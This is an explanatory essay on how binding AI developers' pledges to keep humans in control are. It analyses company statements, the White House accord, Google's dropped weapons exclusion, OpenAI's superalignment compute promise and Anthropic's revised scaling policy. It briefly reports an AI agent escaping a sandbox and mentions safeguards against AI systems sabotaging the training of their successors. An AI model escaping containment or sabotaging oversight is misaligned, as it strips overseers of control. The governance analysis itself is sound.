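# Enforceable and revocable pledges by AI developers to keep humans in control

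## What a human-oversight pledge promises and what makes it binding

A human-oversight pledge is an AI developer's promise that people will remain able to supervise, correct, limit or stop its AI systems. The most consequential pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes define these developers by computing power and revenue. Companies have made such promises in blog posts, charters and contracts, and legislators have begun turning some of them into legal duties.

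A pledge is revocable if the company can repeal it alone, immediately and without legal consequences, as it usually can with a statement on its own website. A pledge is enforceable if someone outside management can obtain a legal remedy when the company breaches it. A pledge can be both, since a company might owe damages for breaking a promise that it was free to withdraw the day before. The size of the penalty for a breach is therefore a poor guide to how hard the pledge is to revoke.

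### From one operator to all of humanity

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. In its smallest form, oversight means that one person can stop or correct one system. The paper's example is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. The paper adds slower layers of oversight above the radiologist's. A developer may watch performance over many cases and retrain a system that has drifted. A compliance officer may order the retraining because a regulation or contract requires it.

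*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) repeats the usual labels for the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for approval before it acts. A human "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. A human "in command" decides whether to use the system at all.

At the extreme, a pledge would preserve humanity's ability to set its own goals. People might willingly give up that ability if an ideology in favour of doing so gained ground, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats as a real possibility.

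Developers call their pledges "pro-human" to set themselves against successionism, the view that AI may rightly replace humanity. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir", and criticises it because many people who reject successionism still want some posthuman species to take over. The companies disagree about a milder idea, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect and often favour this, and that executives at Meta and OpenAI have spoken against it. Anthropic replied that its chief executive has often argued for human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine oversight.

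No single event would clearly breach a promise about humanity as a whole. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* puts "humanity's control over its own future" ahead of building superintelligence. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a lab that ignores the rules.

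The difficulty of checking whether a vague pledge was kept is older than AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Exports depend on many things besides the government's effort, so nobody can tell whether it kept its word. An American agency made a similar mistake in 1950, when it announced that it would give larger allotments of Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. Because it had not settled the base figures, nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and Schelling judged that the plan "suffered from implausibility".

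Schelling advised attaching a commitment to visible actions, even when the action only stands in for what matters. For example, a rule may have to penalise carrying weapons because their use is harder to police. The sample pledge, an invented promise about AI, follows this advice: "No model is put to work inside the company until a named human committee approves it." Whether people control AI is a matter of judgment, but minutes and server logs can settle whether a committee approved a particular model before its first day of use.

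A company can follow the wording of such a precise pledge and still defeat its purpose. For example, the committee might approve everything without reading it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) does not count such rubber-stamping as meaningful oversight. It also requires an overseer to be able to monitor a running process and intervene in it. The sample pledge covers only the moment before use begins, so it does not promise the committee any power to switch off a model it has already approved.

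*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). The sample pledge gives the committee causal power, but leaves it up to the company whether members see the test results, have time to read them and care about the outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the ability to do it.

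### Five questions for the sample pledge

If a frontier developer adopts the sample pledge, how far the pledge binds the company depends on who can change the text, who can detect a breach, who has standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court), what remedy follows, and who can remove the enforcer. The enforcer is the person or body with the legal power to act on a breach.

A company's management can quickly change a pledge published on a web page. It can usually do the same with a pledge in a safety framework, the company's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against profit, could put the pledge in its charter. It would then have to amend the charter to change the pledge. Changing a pledge would require the other party's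 agreement if it were in a contract, and a legislature's if it were in a statute.

Whoever interprets the pledge can change what it requires without changing its wording. If the company alone decides what counts as a "model" or as being "put to work", it can exempt a lightly retrained version or a six-month trial. Schelling wrote that a party that wants to retreat without looking weak needs an excuse, preferably a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment".

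Breaches of the sample pledge would be especially hard to detect because it concerns what happens inside the company. Employees would know whether the committee had met, but customers, regulators and journalists would find out only if an employee told them or a rule required the company to report the committee's decisions. A promise about public releases would be easier to monitor, since outsiders can at least see that a release has happened.

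Knowing about a breach does not give anyone the right to sue over it. A member of the public has typically paid nothing for the pledge and would struggle to name a loss that the breach caused. A customer whose contract repeats the pledge is in a better position to sue, and a shareholder may be too if the pledge is in the company's charter. But if the customer finds the new model useful or the shareholder profits from it, they may still prefer not to complain.

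Damages compensate a successful claimant for a loss, so they may offer little if a developer ran an unapproved model for a month and nothing went wrong. A fine doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, but it may be small compared with the value of a month's head start. An injunction would come closest to enforcing the promise, because it would order the developer to stop using the model until the committee has decided, but its usefulness depends on how quickly a court acts.

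A pledge can lose its force without any change to its wording if its enforcers can be removed or lose their funding. If the chief executive can replace the committee's members a week before a difficult vote, the company can do as it likes while still complying with the letter of the pledge. Enforcers outside management can be vulnerable too. Shareholders may be able to vote out a director who objects, and a government may be able to dismiss the head of an agency or cut its budget.

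### Breach, repeal and the cost of abandonment

A company that no longer wants to wait for its committee can either deploy the model without approval while the pledge stands, which is a breach, or remove or weaken the pledge before deploying it, which is a repeal. In both cases the same model runs on the same machines without the committee's approval, but only a breach exposes the company to a sanction for breaking its word.

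For this reason, a penalty for breach deters little when a developer can repeal its pledge at will. If a law fined any company a billion dollars for violating its own published safety promises but let companies edit those promises freely, a developer that wanted to skip the committee could delete the sentence requiring it the night before starting the model. The fine would catch companies that were careless or that secretly ignored a pledge while taking credit for it. It would not bind a company that openly withdrew its promise, and it might lead a cautious company to promise less in the first place.

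A short formula captures the comparison. The cost of abandonment is what the company loses by the cheaper of the two ways out:

**cost of abandonment = min(q·s + r1, d + r2)**

The first expression is what a company loses by breaching the pledge. Here q is the chance that somebody detects and punishes the breach, s is the sanction, and r1 is the loss of trust, staff and customers from breaking a promise. The second expression is what the company loses by repealing the pledge, where d is the burden of obtaining consent from whoever must agree and r2 is the same kind of loss as r1, but from withdrawing a promise. "Min" means the smaller of the two expressions. A company abandons the pledge when its gain from doing so exceeds this smaller loss.

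The five questions supply most of the values. Detection, standing and the security of the enforcer's position determine q, the remedy determines s, and the rules for changing the text determine d. For a web page, d is close to zero, but where a change requires consent that takes time, d includes the cost of waiting. If d is zero, the cost of abandonment cannot exceed r2, whatever the sanction. Once q·s + r1 exceeds d + r2, a heavier fine or a more vigilant regulator has no further effect, because the company will choose repeal anyway. Making repeal harder also has no effect if a breach would cost the company little and is unlikely to be noticed, because the company will then choose to breach the pledge.

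The loss of trust on breach, r1, is outside the multiplication because a newspaper can expose a breach that no court punishes. It is still an expected loss, so a company confident of secrecy will put it near zero. It is hard to say in general whether r1 or r2 is larger. People probably resent a broken promise more than a withdrawn one, but a breach may stay hidden, whereas a repeal leaves a changed document that anyone can compare with the old one.

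All these quantities are the company's own estimates, and nobody can measure them very accurately. The formula also leaves out managers who would keep the sample pledge at a loss because they believe in it. This omission matters little, because outsiders need a binding pledge mainly in case those managers stop believing in it or are replaced.

### Schelling on giving up the freedom to choose

Schelling's work on bargaining helps explain why a company would want d or s to be high. The tactics he studied rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing a $16,000 limit is useless if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, because both know that the buyer would rather pay more than lose it.

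So the buyer makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth. The buyer was bluffing about refusing to go higher, but the bet makes the refusal real. The buyer only has to show the seller the bet to gain from having ruled out a higher price.

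A pledge to the public differs from this bet because the company is trying to reassure its audience, not pressure it. Schelling treated that situation separately, as a promise. Textbooks list being sued, as well as suing, among the legal rights of corporations, and Schelling explained why it is a privilege: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Nobody lends to a borrower, or signs a contract with a firm, that no court can reach. An AI developer that wants employees, customers or governments to rely on its committee is in the borrower's position, because a statement it can withdraw without penalty shows only what it intends today.

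Schelling noted that such devices can be undone. In the story of the house, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The forfeit only transfers money between people, so they can cancel it if all of them can get together. Had the buyer made bets with many people, bringing them all into the negotiation might have been too much trouble. In the formula, this point concerns d. One customer whose contract contains the sample pledge may give it up for a discount. Two hundred customers with the same clause are harder to buy out, and a party whose own reputation depends on never renegotiating is harder still.

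Reputation can help enforce a pledge without a court. Schelling, borrowing from the journalist Walter Lippmann, compared this kind of commitment to a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, "but not without creating an uproar". People must know both what the party promised and what it then did, so reputation cannot secure a commitment if the outcome is "inherently not observable". The sample pledge in its bare form has this weakness, since outsiders cannot see when a company starts using a model internally. Publishing each of the committee's decisions would help more than using a stronger adjective in the pledge.

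There is a serious case against binding a company too tightly. Schelling saw that commitment can leave a party stuck in a position from which nobody can move, and he called it a "needless surrender of flexibility" if the other side cannot see and understand it. An AI pledge may also become outdated. A committee suited to approving a few models a year might be the wrong safeguard for a company that runs thousands of variants, and a company that could never alter its pledge would be keeping a useless one. This supports letting the company change the text with the consent of someone who does not share its interest in moving fast, more than it supports letting the company change the text alone.

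Even the firmest pledge can be undone, so "enforceable" is a matter of degree. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it whenever both prefer new terms, and the customer may want the unapproved model as much as the developer does. Legislatures can also repeal statutes. Schelling described American negotiators who could hold firm because the law constrained them, provided it was evident that Congress would not reconvene in time to change it. A statute containing the sample pledge would likewise bind a developer only until the legislature changed it, and the developer could lobby for its repeal.

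## Company statements and public accords without an enforcer

The pledges least like a statute are statements that a company publishes by itself and principles that it endorses together with others. Executives usually sign a company statement. A joint accord usually has an outside host, such as a government or a charity, which provides the occasion and often the text. The promises are broad because everyone involved has to accept them. A company can withdraw by editing its web page or no longer mentioning the accord. It needs nobody's consent and the texts carry no penalty, so the burden of repeal (d) and the sanction for a breach (s) are both close to zero. The company risks only a loss of trust, from either breaking the promise (r1) or taking it back (r2).

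### OpenAI and Microsoft on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026 under the names of Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and they want every frontier lab to commit to the same. So far this is only a preference, and to make it a promise that others could check, OpenAI would have to say what counts as surrendering control and who decides.

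The post proposes that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold. A limit that moves can still bind between moves if somebody other than the company moves it, so Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, is a little harsh in reading OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But the post doesn't settle who would move the limits. Constantin reports that they could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society has no office that can turn down a developer's request.

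OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means roughly that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Outsiders could compare scores if all the labs used the same test text and the same calculation. But perplexity doesn't measure whether people can supervise a model, and the post's first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is so far left to the company's judgment.

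OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its words. In September, after an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), OpenAI by its own account stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI made that decision alone, and the post gives nobody the right to demand another pause. OpenAI also argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs are not left behind. That argument is reasonable, but it also lets OpenAI excuse itself if other labs refuse, by saying that it only ever proposed a joint limit.

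Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's own models, had made its statement a year earlier. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, described advanced AI that would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". The word "always" is part of the definition of humanist superintelligence, which Microsoft says it is working towards. If Microsoft built a system that people could not control, that system would not be humanist superintelligence, and Microsoft would have broken no promise. The statement's other terms are softer, as the systems "tend towards" specific domains and operate "within limits" that Microsoft does not specify.

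### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a run of AI safety failures, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

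1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
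4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord is more concrete than OpenAI's post or Microsoft's statement because it specifies who must be in place and what they must do. It still promises less than the sample pledge. The board committee receives reports and oversees the response to them, but the company can put a model into use without the committee's approval.

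Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving the public.

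The September text contained no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

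Reports differ on how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them binding deadlines, citing the news site Semafor, but added that any repercussions for missing them are unknown. Without a penalty, "binding" can mean little more than "agreed". Stan describes the pledges as voluntary and notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive its first audit a year later. The dates are still useful because, from 1 January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

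The name alone might not reveal much. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real, because two developers could both keep the third commitment with audits of very different quality.

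The accord's overseers also depend on the companies they oversee. A developer picks and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Directors are harder to replace, but Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so he can choose its directors.

Leaving the accord would probably hurt a company more than deleting a blog post would, because it would offend a president whose administration buys AI systems and controls the export of advanced chips. That makes r2 substantial for now, but it depends on the president's continued interest. A company can also avoid the harm by staying in the accord and doing the minimum.

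### Who signed the Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles III held for AI leaders at a Scottish estate in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants and published it on 4 December. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles, which call for AI that serves people and the environment and is "safe, honest and transparent by design", for caution in developing the most advanced systems, and for human accountability where the stakes are highest. They also cover work, education and the fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

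It is unclear whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions no signing and names no signatories. It says that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies contributed to developing the principles. It quotes George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, as saying that "we welcome" them; if OpenAI had signed, he would more naturally have said so. It is safer to conclude that the companies took part in the drafting and that some have publicly endorsed the result. Until the foundation or a company publishes a list of signatories, there is too little evidence to treat the principles as a commitment by any particular company.

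A signature would have little legal effect. The foundation says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and offers them as values against which people can judge their choices. A signature would matter for reputation, because it is easier to accuse a company of breaking its word if it has given it.

Putting the five questions to all four texts gives these answers:

| Question | OpenAI's post | Microsoft AI's statement | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
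|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the text? | OpenAI | Microsoft | The signatories, but a company can leave alone | The Ditchley Foundation, but a company can drop its support alone |
| Who can detect a breach? | Mostly staff; outsiders can read published scores | Mostly staff, if anyone can agree on what a breach is | Auditors and directors; outsiders can check some deadlines | Mostly staff, and only for the more specific principles |
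| Who has standing under the text? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What remedy follows? | None | None | None | None |
| Who can remove the enforcer? | There is none | There is none | There is none; the company chooses its auditor | There is none |

A company that lies about having kept one of these promises may face a claim for deceiving customers or investors, but that claim would rest on general law, not on the four texts.

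### How companies kept the 2023 White House commitments

An earlier accord offers some evidence of whether companies keep such promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change. They did not directly promise that people could stop or correct a model.

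The scope of the White House accord changed within two months. The July version, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied its model-specific commitments only to models more powerful than anything then on the market. A company behind the leaders could therefore have released its best model ever without having to test it under the accord. The later version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

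Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Each of the 16 companies earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

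The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among eleven companies with zero. The overall average of 53.3% includes Palantir's points, so 22.9% is probably the right figure. Companies scored next lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%, and only slightly higher on testing for dangerous behaviour.

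The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. This overstates the companies' performance, because many of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was 83.9%.

One indicator that bears directly on human oversight was whether a company had empowered its trust and safety team by giving it adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Three years after the first commitments, the second layer of the Trump accord again calls for companies to empower an internal team. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed both documents, but in 2024 none of them had public documents showing that they had such a team.

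These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. A company can have good reason to keep quiet about security, since details of its defences would help an attacker. The method could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

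The scores also cannot show that the pledge caused the behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had reason to do that anyway to sell the models. The early signatories scored higher than the later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, so researchers had to rely on blog posts and technical reports for information that a government could have requested directly.

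### Google's weapons exclusion and OpenAI's 20%

Two older promises were more specific than most of the 2023 commitments, and the companies abandoned them in different ways.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. These listed "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google warned that the list might evolve.

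On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for AI leadership and saying that democracies should lead AI development. The new principles promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Outsiders could have checked a contract against the old list, but Google would interpret the new principles itself. Human rights organisations criticised the change, but nobody could block it.

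In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

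The wording made the promise hard to check. "Secured to date" fixed the total as of July 2023, so the promised amount would be a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. Like the aid agency in Schelling's example, OpenAI left out the base figures, in this case how much computing power it had and how much of the 20% the team would get each year. Only insiders could see the shortfall, and they had reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

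Google repealed its promise, while OpenAI, if Kahn's sources are right, breached a promise that remained on its website. The formula suggests why. Journalists and employees can often find out about a weapons contract, so a breach would have embarrassed Google more than deleting the list did. Hardly anyone can see how a company divides its computing power, so OpenAI could expect few consequences from a breach, at least until the people running the project resigned. Whether a company repeals or breaches an unenforced pledge it wants to abandon depends largely on whether outsiders could detect the breach.

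The Google case also shows that r2 can fall over time. In 2018 the company faced a revolt by staff it badly needed. By 2025 several of its rivals were already working with the military, and the same promise had become easier to drop. The protection that a company's reputation gives a new pledge may be largely gone by the time the pledge becomes inconvenient.

### Why make a pledge that nobody can enforce?

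Speed is one reason. The six companies signed the Trump accord on the day of a White House meeting and had deadlines within ten weeks. Congress was at an impasse, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the proposals of an earlier congressional task force as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. Voluntary pledges can also cover companies in different countries more easily than laws can. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu and the Emirati firm G42, signed the same safety commitments, which no single legislature could have imposed on all of them.

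Companies can also use a voluntary pledge to try different ways of meeting a goal before lawmakers settle on one. Wang and colleagues add that companies can then pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but noted that it left other questions unanswered.

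Critics can check a company's conduct against its published promises. Leike's complaint about computing power would have attracted less attention if OpenAI had never mentioned 20%. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because those companies had agreed to a written text. Such checks work much better for a number or a date than for a phrase such as "protecting children", which two honest readers can interpret differently.

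A pledge can also reassure people who have no good reason to be reassured. Wang and colleagues warn that a company's public commitment can create an illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. A pledge may also take pressure off legislators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. If Congress agrees with Sacks, the accord will have delayed the law it could have laid the groundwork for. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm from AI.

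Competition makes the problem worse. A lab that slows down for safety needs assurance that its rivals will do the same, which is OpenAI's own argument for shared limits. An accord without checks cannot provide that assurance, because each company knows that any of them can breach it with little penalty, and that the others know this too. Even a company that wants to comply may then decide that doing so would put it at too great a disadvantage. Under such an accord, companies will mostly keep the promises that require little sacrifice.

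Unenforced texts are more useful as drafts of later law. The 2023 commitments were explicitly "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and Basu found a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" in the Trump accord. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the evidence that would show compliance, fit each company's role and require public reports, for example after six months. A legislator could start with the accord's four layers, then define an independent auditor, set a deadline for the audit and add a penalty.

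The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which can take a long time. Trump has since revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody has formally withdrawn the commitments, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

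## Safety frameworks that companies write and can rewrite

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which are more detailed than the statements and accords they sign. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced a rewrite of its policy.

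Anthropic's policy is the best one to study closely because the company has revised it eight times and keeps the old versions online, several with the changes marked.

### From a threshold to a published decision

Safety frameworks usually move from a capability threshold to a test, a required safeguard, a decision and a publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

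Testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold is difficult. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such a study finishes. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says that in such cases it has put the safeguards in place anyway.

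The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), limits on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months, with some passages redacted.

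Two other thresholds concern human control more directly. One covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets, especially inside AI companies, and could sabotage the training or testing of their successors. Anthropic promises to describe these systems' abilities, how it monitors them and the overall risk. It expects to be able to make a strong case that they will not carry out such sabotage, but doesn't guarantee that it can. The other threshold covers systems that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. In that case, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

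Anthropic has discretion at every step, since it writes the threshold, chooses the test and judges the result. Some discretion is unavoidable while the science of testing is this immature, but the policy also lets the company interpret its own rules. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

### Who can change the policy

Under the amendment clause in Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board of directors approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog.

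Consultation lets the trust object to changes but not veto them. The clause sets no notice period and protects no part of the policy from change. Since the clause is part of the policy, the same people could amend it in the same way. Management needs the board's approval to change the policy, which makes it somewhat firmer than a blog post. But the directors are part of the company, so the company can still repeal any of these promises without outside consent. California and New York penalise some breaches of published frameworks, but Anthropic complies with those laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

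Anthropic has changed its safety requirements shortly before they applied. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Later that month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic justified the narrower standard by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly did not depend on theft, which may well be right.

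### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. GovAI found the same elements in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, so the commitment to pause lasted almost two and a half years.

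Anthropic's promise to stop if it could not meet its own requirements applied regardless of what its rivals did, which made it much stronger than most voluntary pledges. But the company had deliberately left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, so it had not yet written most of the requirements for the most dangerous models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that promise on 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what would keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The most demanding safeguards, which had been a condition for building the next model, are now among these recommendations.

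Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that a threshold had been reached. The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had acted slowly. Some safeguards also appeared impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report on model weight security from the research organisation RAND that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

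Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It dropped the promise because a pause might become due in the future, although none had yet.

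Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the change among his criticisms of Anthropic, describing it as an abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility, according to a summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also listed safety measures that had been costly to the company, including strict filters against biological misuse and support for California's AI safety law.

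A harsher criticism is that a promise to pause never bound Anthropic if it could drop the promise under competitive pressure. Competition is the main reason a developer would want to continue with inadequate safeguards, so a pledge that can be dropped because of competition fails when people most need it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, partly conceded the premise in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of his personal views. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could nevertheless easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

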